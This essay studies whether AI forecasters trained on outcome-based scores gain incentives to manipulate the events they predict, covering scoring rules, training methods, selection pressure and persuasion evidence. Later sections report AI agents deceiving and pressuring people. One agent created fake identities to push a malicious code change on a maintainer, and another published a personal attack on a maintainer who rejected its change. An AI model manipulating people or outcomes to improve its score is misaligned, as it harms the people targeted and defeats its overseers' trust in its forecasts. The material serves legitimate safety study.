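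| Published chance of a run | Actual chance once published | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The accurate forecast of 60% scores far worse than either a calming forecast or an alarming one. The best score comes from announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run nearly certain. The formula is only an illustration, and a slightly different one would favour the calming forecast. A predictor that maximised its score would therefore choose whether the bank survives or fails based on small details of how readers react.

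The winning forecast is also false, since the chance is 94.6%, not 100%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions on how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate, leaving aside forecasts at the ends of the scale.

Suppose, in a milder case, that adding 10 points to a forecast adds 2 points to the event's chance, and that a forecast of 80% would be exactly right. The predictor gets its best expected score by exaggerating to 90%, although the real chance is then only 82%. Its forecast is wrong by 8 points, while its expected score improves from 0.160 to 0.154.

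Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* also finds that proper scoring rules for yes/no questions can reward experts for manipulating the world with their predictions. Oesterheld and colleagues' proofs assume that the forecaster already knows how its forecasts change events. A forecaster that has to guess how readers will react, and guesses wrong, could lose more by falsely forecasting 100% than by forecasting honestly.

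### Small gains on many questions

A bettor's gain depends on the stake. A plain Brier score limits a predictor's gain on any one question to 0.25, the gain from making a toss-up certain.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, rewarded a model with the negative of its Brier score, so each forecast earned between −1 and 0. Training on 7,076 closed questions improved the model's average Brier score on 965 fresh questions from 0.1861 to 0.1648. To improve as much only by influencing events, the untrained model would have had to make the outcomes of about 82 toss-up questions certain, roughly one question in twelve.

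Changing a close ranking takes much less influence. Another model in the study, trained with a different proper rule, scored 0.1653 on the same questions. Making two toss-ups certain would have been just enough to put it ahead. The events were already over, so neither model could have done this. Influence over a few questions is a poor substitute for skill, but it could decide which of two similar models a developer keeps.

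A failed attempt to change the event hurts a predictor less than a bettor. If a fix fails, the bettor loses the stake, and a few failures can use up all the bettor's money. A Brier-scored predictor has no bankroll, and one bad forecast worsens its score by at most 1 point on one question among thousands. If its forecast allows for failure, the attempt need not worsen its score on average. Suppose an attempt to raise a toss-up to 95% works one time in ten. The overall chance is then 54.5%, and reporting that figure still improves the expected score by 0.002.

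That is a hundredth of the gain from a sure fix, whereas a bettor with contracts on the same event would still get a tenth. A predictor doesn't risk ruin, so it has one less reason not to interfere, but unreliable influence over toss-ups gains it almost nothing.

The calculation is different for events that already lean one way. A predictor that could add 5 percentage points to the chance of every event standing at 80% would improve its average score on those questions by 0.0325, more than the 0.0213 that Turtel and colleagues' model gained from training. It would gain by making many already expected results slightly more likely, without ever needing to produce an upset. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in the Paris and Spotify cases.

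One intervention could also improve a predictor's score on several questions. For example, a single reading at one weather station settles every FutureWorld temperature question about that city and day.

### Agents that trade with an operator's money

An agent that buys contracts can gain from changing the event in the same way a bettor can. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models could not borrow, and each could put at most 15% of its $10,000 account into one market. At 20 cents each, the $1,500 limit buys 7,500 contracts. Making the event certain would add $6,000 to their expected value, or 60% of the starting account. A limit on the stake caps what an agent can lose, but it still allows a large gain when the contracts are priced low.

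The trial ranked models by account value, counting open positions at the price other traders were currently offering for them. An agent could therefore move up the ranking before settlement if those offers rose, so manipulating prices would have been another way to win.

People already give AI agents real money to trade. According to *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), AI agents were routinely holding and moving money in public markets by the middle of that year. In one of the paper's two main datasets, users funded 3,505 accounts, each run by a language model, which traded cryptocurrency tokens for 21 days in February and March. These tokens do not settle on the outcome of an outside event, so nobody could win a trade by fixing one.

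AI agents trade on prediction markets too. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes one that its developers ran on a live Polymarket account. The Kalshi agents that Grigera Naón reports on can trade on events such as interest rate decisions, regulatory approvals and a company's quarterly shipments. These agents follow fixed rules and can't influence any of those events. A customer who works in the company's shipping department might be able to influence its shipments, but that would be ordinary manipulation by a person who uses an agent to place trades.

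The money in all these cases belongs to the operator or customer, so profit matters to the agent only indirectly. The operator may instruct it to make money, or may keep the models that earn money and drop those that don't. Zhang and colleagues describe their trial as creating "natural selection pressure" of this kind.

Training directly on live profits is harder. *Beyond Forecasting* calls it infeasible on a large scale, because every exploratory trade spends real money in a market that takes days to resolve. Live training on forecasts spends no money on wrong answers, which lose only points.

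AI models have not made much money from honest trading so far. The six models that lost heavily on Kalshi did better on Polymarket, where they could choose their own markets and traded for about half as long, but they still lost 1.1% on average. The two groups of cryptocurrency agents showed no skill at predicting which way prices would move. All of these models were released by the middle of 2026, and newer ones may do better. A bettor or AI agent whose forecasts are no better than the market's can expect at best to break even before fees, so any expected profit has to come from something other than forecasting.

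## Does training on outcomes teach a model to influence them?

An outcome-scored predictor could often improve its score by changing events, but training won't necessarily produce a model that tries to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise a learner's score. It is revealed if the learner, with enough capacity and training, would adopt that behaviour more often than chance. It is pursued if the learner behaves that way. For example, any model would score better if it memorised the answers to its final test, but developers prevent this incentive from being revealed by keeping the test out of the training data.

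The scoring rule largely determines whether there is an incentive to influence events. Whether a model acts on that incentive depends on the training method and on what the model can do while a question is open.

### From attempt to update

Developers train forecasters by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and a program makes the better attempts more likely in future. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). One round of it works like this:

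1. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. Each attempt, called a rollout, can include web searches and written reasoning.
2. Each rollout ends with a probability.
3. When the answer is available, the program scores each probability, usually with the negative of the Brier score.
4. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make above-average rollouts more likely and below-average ones less likely.

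Suppose four rollouts forecast 40%, 60%, 70% and 90% for an event whose true chance is 70%. The table shows how far each rollout's reward is above or below the group's average.

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.205 | +0.295 | −0.055 |
| 60% | −0.005 | +0.095 | +0.025 |
| 70% | +0.065 | −0.035 | +0.035 |
| 90% | +0.145 | −0.355 | −0.005 |

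On any single question, the update favours a forecast that was too high or too low. The honest 70% scores best only on average over many questions. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) criticises outcome rewards partly because a lucky guess can earn more than a well-supported forecast, and warns that these rewards may reinforce shortcuts.

The update also strengthens every step of a rollout that scored well, including searches that found nothing useful. If the rollout happened to include an action that made its forecast come true, the update would strengthen that action too, even if the model didn't understand why it helped.

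### Training on closed questions

Most AI forecasters learn from questions that have already closed. *OpenForecaster*, a forum post about one such model, explains that feedback on future events would take at least weeks. A language model has no information about events after its training data ends, so developers can train it to predict those events even though they have already happened.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way. They took 10,000 closed Polymarket questions, picked a random date when each was still open, and gave the model news headlines from before that date. Software from Lightning Rod Labs generated another 100,000 questions, so Han and colleagues' summary implies that more of the 110,000 were Polymarket events than actually were. The model saw each question only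 once, because it could have remembered the answer the second time. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts from the trained model had a Brier score of 0.190. The untrained model scored 0.215, OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and Polymarket's own prices scored 0.151.

More recent projects also train the model to find its own evidence. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes an agent that learned to search for information on closed Polymarket questions. Its developers hid the market's prices, leaving research and prior knowledge as its "only paths to reward". Ye and colleagues, who argue that waiting for live outcomes "makes training impractical", built Forecast-Dojo for this kind of work. It contains 1,568 closed events and 18.8 million dated news articles, and an agent can return to the same past date repeatedly. In a test using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model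 learns from recorded examples, the tuned model forecast later events better than the original.

In AlphaBet, Ye and colleagues added reinforcement learning. They scored each dated forecast separately, which turned the 1,028 training events into 3,965 tasks. The model's top choice was correct on 50.5% of test questions, up from 41.6%.

In all these projects, the answer is fixed before the model forecasts, so an incentive to influence the event is absent during training.

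Developers can also train a model on open questions without waiting for the outcome. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, rewarded models for matching Polymarket's current price on its 512 most heavily traded questions. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the market's odds than Claude Sonnet 3.5, a much larger model. A model trained this way would get no reward for changing one of these events, because the reward doesn't depend on the result. The drawback is that the model learns to imitate the market. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting*, a forum post by a developer who has tried both methods, reports that training on prices carries over poorly to other kinds of question.

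### Training on open questions

FutureWorld does wait for the outcome. Every day, the system collects an average of about 2,047 candidate questions from 72 websites. A language model removes questions that can't be settled from public evidence, are unimportant, or would be unsafe to publish. A further step keeps 500 of the rest, balancing the subjects and reducing near-duplicates. The model being trained answers each question four times, and the system stores the attempts.

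The system looks up the results the following evening. Over five observed days, it could not retrieve an answer for an average of 35.65% of questions, sometimes because an event was late or cancelled. It discards these questions, leaving roughly 320 a day.

Han and colleagues trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days. They saved a copy after each day and tested all the copies on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy generally rose from one copy to the next, while the Brier score and the calibration error (the gap between stated probabilities and how often events happened) fell. The gains covered most subjects. The trained models also improved on kinds of question they had not been trained on, such as predicting a number, and sometimes beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

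In this set-up, the model's actions could in principle affect its reward. The model searches while the event is still open, and the training update encourages or discourages its search queries, so a query that made a forecast come true would earn a reward. But the model can only search and make forecasts, and the system stores the forecasts instead of publishing them, so nobody can react to them. Searching for information about an event generally doesn't change it. A query could conceivably affect a question about what people search for, but a few queries would have little effect on the total.

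Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with Open Worlds*, describe a newer live system, EvoForesight, that further separates outcome rewards from web access. Each day it uses 125 news websites to write questions about events due to resolve the next day. One set of agents searches for evidence, and another makes the forecast from the saved results. Outcome rewards update only the forecasting part, which has no web access. The searching part improves through written advice drawn from earlier searches, and the judge of its behaviour has no access to the outcomes. Chen and colleagues separated the two parts because live search results depend on when the search runs, which makes them awkward to train on. Preventing influence seems to have been a side effect. The system ranked first on FutureX, a weekly forecasting leaderboard, three weeks in a row.

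### Four attempts at one event

GRPO has another side effect because it compares rollouts on the same question, and one rollout's influence on the event can improve the others' scores too. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and one of four rollouts raises it to 85%, then forecasts 85%. Its expected Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.1275. The other three, which did nothing and still forecast 80%, improve to 0.13. The rollout that influenced the event is ahead by only 0.0025, less than a tenth of its 0.0325 improvement.

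A rollout that changes an event's probability by d scores d² higher than the other rollouts, whatever the starting probability. The rest of the gain goes to every rollout and disappears when the program subtracts the group's average. Small pushes toward likely outcomes therefore gain almost nothing here, though they are the easiest way for a plainly scored predictor to improve its score. A big push on an uncertain event keeps its value. For example, raising the probability from 50% to 95% still puts the rollout 0.2025 ahead of others that forecast 50%.

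This protection is partial. The original form of GRPO also divides each rollout's lead by the spread of rewards in the group, which can turn a tiny lead into a large update. Turtel and colleagues removed that step because it encouraged extreme forecasts. With it, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were within 10 points of 0% or 100%, compared with 7.9% without it. The protection also applies only to comparisons on the same events. A developer who compares this month's model with last month's on different questions gives the model full credit for any score it gained by influencing outcomes.

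### How influence could arise anyway

In practice, then, outcome training has offered models almost no reward for influence. Hudson lists four ways in which a model could still come to influence outcomes:

- The model searches over possible forecasts and chooses the one with the best expected score.
- Some selection pressure other than gradient descent (the gradual adjustment of parameters) favours models that influence events.
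- A model that learned from past events goes into use where it can affect outcomes, and its behaviour generalises badly.
- Developers create powerful models by a process other than gradient updates.

Search inside the model is hard to rule out by looking at scores. One model might report whatever the evidence supports, while another works out which report will score best and gives that. On closed questions they give the same answers, because a proper scoring rule makes the honest report the best one, so replay training can't favour either. In the hospital that gives extra care only above a 70% forecast, the first model would report its best estimate, while the second would report 70% if it could predict how the hospital would react. The usual measures of these systems, accuracy and calibration on closed questions, would not tell a developer which kind of model they had.

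One experiment provides some evidence on how behaviour carries over from past to live questions. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* describes a version of DeepSeek V3.1 trained in an imitation of the internet, with old Wikipedia pages, archived websites and dated news. In March 2026, one version entered live forecasting competitions on the site Metaculus and won a few hundred dollars. It did better with ordinary live tools than with the restricted ones from training. The developer saw no sign that the model had noticed during training that it was working in the past.

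The model seems to have carried over skill in finding and weighing evidence, the only thing that replay could reward. But replay doesn't discourage influence either. If a general-purpose model already had some tendency to contact the people involved in a question, it would have no occasion to do so while training on closed questions with search tools, so the training wouldn't weaken that tendency. The developer argues that training forecasters is safer than training agents, because the reward is simple and the model can stay "read-only" until it answers. The post still recommends keeping the forecaster air-gapped, meaning cut off from outside networks.

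Some agents already improve by keeping notes, without any change to their parameters. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) describes agents that revise structured notes on a question while it is still open. Forecasting repeatedly with the same computing power, but without the notes, produced only part of the improvement. Notes could spread a way of influencing outcomes faster than gradient updates could. If an agent with an email account noted that a message to the organisers had settled a question early, every later run could read the note after that single success, and so could a developer.

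### Selection among many learners

Krueger and colleagues tested selection pressure directly, using population-based training. This method runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It also randomly changes settings such as how fast each copy learns.

In one test, a learner had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one made the other easier to predict on the next step. In another test, the learner played a game against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more immediately but lost the learner a full point on the next turn. The learner was trained only on the immediate reward, so it should always have defected.

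Ordinary learners almost always behaved as intended, but with population-based training and a large population, many gave up reward now to make the next step easier. No learner had to plan this. Learners that happened to do it had better scores when the best were copied, so their behaviour spread. Larger populations and more frequent copying made it more common.

One learner went wrong even without selection. It used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Its current move usually matched its last one, so its value estimate for cooperating included benefits that came from having cooperated before.

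Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that learned which articles users would click. In the simulation, showing people a topic increased their interest in it, and people who disliked the articles used the service less. With population-based training, the service's predictions improved faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only among learners that were more than 60% accurate. The simulation shows that selection for accuracy can favour changing the audience when that is possible. It can't show how much real readers change, because it assumes that articles change people.

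To address the problem, they moved learners between separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited the next learner to arrive. This nearly eliminated the problem in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation.

Developers of forecasting models do something similar by hand when they train several versions and keep the one with the best score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows how this can reward overconfidence even when no model can affect an event. In September 2024, the answers to many questions about 2025 depended on who would win the US presidential election. A forecaster that treated one result as certain had a better chance of finishing first than one that allowed for both. FutureWorld's benchmark leaves out unresolved questions, so a model able to delay events could raise its average by postponing those it had forecast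 badly.

People can also make a predictor look better by adapting to its predictions. In one study in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 participants chose between taking one box and taking two in each of five rounds, and learned after each round what an AI had predicted. When the AI always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose significantly because more participants took two. When it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed about the same. The AI's method never changed, but anyone choosing a predictor by its recent progress would have preferred the one that always predicted two boxes.

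Hudson's own experiments, published in 2025, tested a more direct kind of training. A simulated decision-maker used a model's forecasts for eight possible actions to choose one, and the training showed the model how changes in its forecasts would change the choice. The model learned to steer the choice toward predictable actions, which made its forecasts for the chosen action more accurate. After an early rise, its accuracy across all eight actions fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. The steering decreased when Hudson stopped showing the model its effect on the choice, which is similar to training only on past data. Making forecasters compete reduced it faster. These were small simulations with artificial outcomes, but they show that a model can learn to influence outcomes when training rewards it, so it matters that today's forecasting projects don't.

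### Does a model have to stumble on influence first?

A sceptic can point out that reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model already does, so it can't teach a model to influence events if no rollout ever does. FutureWorld scored roughly 10,000 rollouts for each model in eight days. A model that tried to influence an event in one of every 10,000 rollouts would have tried about once in that time.

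A single success would also teach the model very little. In the example of a push from 80% to 85%, the influencing rollout leads by 0.0025 on average, but luck moves that lead up or down by about 0.036 on each question. The lead would stand out clearly from chance only after roughly 800 such attempts. A push from 50% to 95% would stand out after about four, but few accidental pushes are that effective.

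Models have easier ways to score well than influencing outcomes. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can look up the odds on sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi, which takes one search, and that this could be a substantial advantage. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn more generally, in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, that forecasting models can earn rewards without learning to reason properly. Krueger and colleagues note that a learner may not act on a revealed incentive because another one dominates it.

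The learners in the 2020 tests had to find the profitable behaviour by accident, but a general-purpose language model doesn't start from random moves. It has read many accounts of people lobbying, advertising, asking favours and making threats. If it can send messages, it may try to influence someone whenever it considers how to get a better score, and training then only has to reinforce the attempts that work. The news simulation fits this argument loosely, since only the stronger learners made extra use of their power over the audience.

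A model can know how to influence people without being inclined to, though. Developers train general-purpose models not to deceive or pressure people, which should make attempts rarer. The sceptic's argument seems right for small models that can only search, but it is much weaker for a capable agent that can contact people and trains on open questions for months.

Published projects have not combined all of these ingredients. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post by the forecasting company Mantic, the most successful systems in forecasting tournaments had combined general-purpose models such as Gemini 3 and GPT-5 with specialised research tools, apparently without training the models to forecast. Mantic did train a model on outcomes, but Han and colleagues report that the training used about 10,000 past questions and that the research was complete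 before training began. The live systems train on open questions, but their tools can only read information.

### Is there a documented case?

There appears to be no documented case of a forecasting model changing an event to improve its score. The experiment with the boxes comes closest, because people's behaviour moved toward the AI's prediction, but that AI only repeated one prediction and had no score to improve.

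In 2025, Lee and colleagues listed self-fulfilling predictions among the challenges for forecasting AI, so researchers in the field know of the risk. The lack of cases of models learning to influence outcomes is reassuring about existing systems. It is weak evidence about agents with more freedom, because replay training can't produce such a case and the live projects gave their models almost no means of influencing outcomes. A more informative experiment would give a capable agent open questions about a group of simulated people, a way to write to them, and a reward based on what they did. Researchers could then track how often the agent wrote to them and what it asked for as training went on.

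## How cheaply and how widely could an AI predictor influence events?

Bettors have had to reach a thermometer, recruit a player or trade at a loss to influence an event, and each method worked on only one kind of contract. An AI predictor would mostly need computing time, which its operator buys anyway.

How much this ease of influence matters depends on the predictor's reach, meaning the range of events it could affect. It could affect them in up to four ways: through the forecasts it publishes, its conversations with people, the actions it takes through tools and accounts, and the combined effect of many copies behaving alike. A bettor can also talk and act, but few people change their plans because of a stranger's bet, and one person can hold only a limited number of conversations.

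### Forecasts that people act on

In 1954 the economists Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which can alter them. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace this concern to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economy it described, and that a single dominant forecast would have more effect than several competing ones.

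*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) turns this idea into a measurement. A firm's performative power is the largest amount by which it could change its users' behaviour, on average, through any one action open to it, such as publishing a different set of forecasts.

Suppose 1,000 drivers leaving a concert all use one navigation app. Each driver counts as 1 if the app's forecast makes them take a different road and 0 if it doesn't. If the app's most influential possible forecast would divert 300 of them, the app's performative power over these drivers is 0.3. Testing only one forecast gives a lower bound, since another forecast might divert more drivers.

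A firm with this power has two ways to predict well. It can learn what people do, or it can steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a video platform that rewards creators for being consistent, so that their audiences become more predictable. The split between learning and steering can be written as

score after publication = score under present conditions + change caused by publication

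Suppose a viewer has a 60% chance of watching a video, and that showing it at the top of the page would raise the chance to 80%. A platform that puts it there and forecasts 80% has an expected Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. If the platform didn't move the video, the same forecast would have an expected score of 0.28, and an honest forecast of 60% would have 0.24. Moving the video improves the 80% forecast's expected score by 0.12, which more than offsets the 0.04 lost by not forecasting 60%.

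Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm's gain from steering is at most a fixed multiple of its performative power. The Brier score gives a simple version of this limit. A predictor that can move an event's chance by at most d, where d is no more than one half, can improve its expected score by at most d(1 − d). With one percentage point of influence, the largest possible improvement is 0.0099, which requires turning a 99% chance into a certainty. Moving a toss-up by one point improves the expected score by 0.0001.

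Competition reduces a firm's power to influence people through its predictions. In one theoretical model, people spend money or effort changing themselves so that a firm's predictor will treat them better, as a loan applicant might. A monopolist can make them spend up to the full value of the service, and it has the most power if it can tailor its decisions to individuals. When two firms offer identical services, people can switch between them, and the power of both firms falls to zero. Competition may reduce the power of real forecasters less, because they are less interchangeable and because two services built on the same AI model may give the same forecast.

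Performative power is an average, so it can miss the influence that matters for a bet. A chatbot that changes the behaviour of one user in 100,000 has tiny performative power, but it could still change the outcome being forecast if that user has the deciding vote.

A predictor has the most influence where an institution already bases decisions on its forecasts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank that charges applicants more if its model rates them as likely to default. The extra interest makes default more likely, so the forecast helps to fulfil itself. Some hospitals use forecasts of death when deciding whether to withdraw life-saving treatment, which creates a similar risk. Forecasts of readmission tend to work the other way, because a high-risk patient gets follow-up care that may keep them out of hospital. These predictors can affect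 outcomes without persuading anyone, and each new forecast costs almost nothing.

### Do election forecasts change who votes?

Election forecasts are a harder test, because millions of readers each decide for themselves what to do. In 2016, forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of becoming US president. Her defeat led the political scientist Solomon Messing to wonder in Good Authority whether these forecasts had made people too confident of the result.

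An election forecast can give a candidate's expected share of the vote or their chance of winning. If a candidate is expected to get 52% of the vote, with a standard error of 2 points, their chance of winning is about 84%, which sounds like a landslide. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) compared the two formats in experiments and found that forecasts of the chance of winning made people more certain of the result and confused many of them. The researchers also had people play a game for money in which voting had a cost. Players voted less often when the forecast gave a very high or very low chance of winning, according to Pew Research Center's *Use of election forecasts in campaign coverage can confuse voters*.

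If a forecast lowers turnout, it becomes less accurate when the favourite's supporters stay at home because they think the race is won, and more accurate when the underdog's supporters give up. To gain from this effect, a predictor would first have to identify which group responds more, which might differ from one election to the next.

A game also makes voting a simple calculation of costs and benefits, which real voting may not be. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) showed real voters polls indicating either a close race or a lopsided one during the 2010 elections for US state governors. The polls changed people's beliefs about how close the race was, but not how likely they were to vote. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little effect on turnout. Polls are a different format from win probabilities, so these results don't flatly contradict those from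 the game. Still, the field experiments are better evidence about real elections, and they suggest that a forecast can change what people expect without changing whether they vote.

Distorting a prediction market's forecast costs money. In 2024 a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump and temporarily raised Trump's odds. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated such traders and found that the size of the distortion depended on their share of the market's money and on how wrong their valuation was. The distortion lasted longer when other traders copied the market price. An AI forecaster with a large audience could publish an equally wrong number without spending anything. Smart and colleagues consider it an open question whether market odds affect how people vote.

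### Persuasion in conversation

An AI predictor can respond to a person's objections in conversation, which it can't do by publishing a number. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 people in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale. In the most persuasive set-up, a conversation moved people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start.

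When the researchers contacted participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the original shift from talking to the model GPT-4o remained. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Personalising the arguments made little difference, which weighs against the idea that knowing about each user would give a chatbot unusual power. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

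In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot about the candidates before the 2024 US election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual estimate for a television advertisement. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points.

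These effects are large for political persuasion, but an AI would need a great many conversations to change a national result. Suppose, generously, that a conversation makes 4 voters in 100 switch sides. Each switch changes the gap between the candidates by two votes, so moving the margin by one percentage point requires 0.5% of all voters to switch. The chatbot would have to talk to one voter in eight, or 1.25 million people in a country with 10 million voters, and push them all the same way. The people in the experiments were also taking part in a study, whereas most chatbot users aren't looking for a political argument.

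Persuading one person can have a larger effect on an outcome when few people decide it. Suppose eight members of a council are evenly split on closing a library and the ninth is undecided. A conversation that makes the ninth member 10 percentage points more likely to vote yes makes the closure 10 points more likely. This improves the predictor's expected Brier score by only 0.01 if the member was 50% likely to vote yes, but by 0.07 if the member was already 80% likely to. A councillor who has sat through the public meetings is presumably harder to persuade than someone answering questions about a randomly chosen issue. But the predictor has to reach only one person, and that person may well ask a chatbot for help with the budget papers.

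### An agent that tried to get its code accepted

The best evidence about the third lever, actions, comes from a test unrelated to forecasting. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, set several models a cybersecurity challenge. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as was standard in their tests at the time.

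AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get the data through real people. The model proposed a malicious change to a public software project, then created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and no resulting harm.

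A bettor would need time, some technical skill and several convincing false identities to apply this kind of pressure. The model did it all as a by-product of another task. The incident also shows that a capable agent can open accounts for itself if the network allows it. AISI had provided the internet connection here so that agents could download tools.

The attempt took few resources, but it failed, and a predictor's score improves very little from unreliable influence over toss-ups. However, AISI noted that in several cases the margin between success and failure was narrow and depended on people being alert.

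In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model had taken the maintainer for part of the exercise. They replayed the incident with simulated responses in place of the real internet, and added to Mythos 5's summary of its progress up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With about four additions, the model correctly answered more than half the time, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

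Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they had said an attack would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never attacked, but its written reasoning more often raised the possibility that the scenario was a test of its behaviour. Good behaviour in a simulation is therefore hard to interpret, and so is bad behaviour, because a model that thinks nobody is real may act worse than it otherwise would.

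These rates may not carry over to forecasting. The challenge was difficult, and a faulty prompt sometimes led the agent to believe it had no legitimate way to finish, whereas a forecaster can always report its best estimate and get a reasonable score. Anthropic (2026) describes a case closer to a forecasting question, which it calls a real-world warning sign. A maintainer of matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts, rejected a code change from an autonomous agent, and the agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Whether a project will accept a particular change is the sort of yes/no question that people write for forecasters.

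### Many copies acting alike

A bettor who recruits helpers must pay them and trust them. An operator can run another copy of a model for the price of the computing time, and the copies will tend to make similar choices, even without communicating, because they have the same parameters. If a million people privately ask the same model whether petrol will run short this week, and each gets the answer "probably", the effect on queues at petrol stations could match that of a front-page headline.

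Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's traffic example shows why the number of users matters. A service that millions of drivers use can reshape traffic, and if a competitor takes half of them, the first service's forecasts have a weaker effect. A second app that relies on the same model wouldn't weaken the effect in the same way, since both apps would send drivers down the same road.

Copies can also build on one another's work without a shared plan. During the AISI tests, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these accounts instead of creating their own.

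A thousand copies of a predictor that can only read the news have no more effect on tomorrow's inflation figure than one copy does. More copies can have more influence when the outcome is a count, such as downloads of an obscure program or views of a web page, because each fetch may add to the total. The buyer of fake plays of "Earrings" inflated a count in a similar way, but needed hundreds of thousands of plays.

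### Reasons to expect little influence

People may ignore most forecasts, and there is some evidence for this. Schools across Wisconsin use a system that predicts which pupils are likely to drop out, so that staff can help them. If staff act on the forecasts effectively, the forecasts should be self-negating. An evaluation by Perdomo and colleagues, described by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, found that the system ranked pupils by risk accurately but couldn't rule out that it had no effect on graduation, even though the schools had built the forecasts into their routine and wanted them to change the outcome.

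Evidence from betting markets is mixed. In the 1990s the economist Colin Camerer placed large random bets on horses and cancelled them before the race, and their effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. The price shifts that Rasooly and Rozzi made on Manifold lasted far longer. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that racegoers may have agreed more on what a horse's price should be, since races are repeated, and that their own shifts may have lasted because the new prices still looked plausible. Markets that had a matching market on another platform were harder to move. A forecast seems to sway people most when they have no firm view and no other forecast to consult, which is the case for many small questions but few famous ones.

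Many of the questions used for training concern events that a published probability is unlikely to change, such as central bank decisions, official statistics, sports results and the weather. Fybish and Susnjak note that feedback loops are less common in weather prediction than in product recommendations or medical diagnosis. A sceptic could cite these examples as evidence that most events are hard to influence, but the builders of the training lists chose which questions to include. An automatic question generator that drew on local news would include more events that depend on a few people.

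The sceptic's case is strongest for a forecaster that can only search. FutureWorld's limits on its models left them almost no influence, but this protection lasts only as long as the limits do. If the operator shows the same model's forecasts to a large audience, the model gains the first lever without any change to its tools. The AISI test shows that a connection meant for fetching data can be enough for an agent to send data, unless something blocks the agent.

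These objections mean that an average forecaster facing an average question has almost no influence. But there are exceptions, and a predictor that answers thousands of questions will come across some.

### Which events are within reach

The table gives rough judgements for a capable model with each lever alone.

| Event | Published forecast | Conversation | Actions through accounts and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
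| Tomorrow's high temperature in a city | none | none | only by getting someone to tamper with the station |
| A national election | slight, direction uncertain | slight, unless the race is very close and the audience huge | slight without a large campaign |
| A council vote with one undecided member | possible if the member reads it | possible | possible |
| Treatment that depends on a patient's risk score | strong | weak unless staff consult the model | strong if the agent can change records |
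| A small software project's release date | slight | possible | strong |

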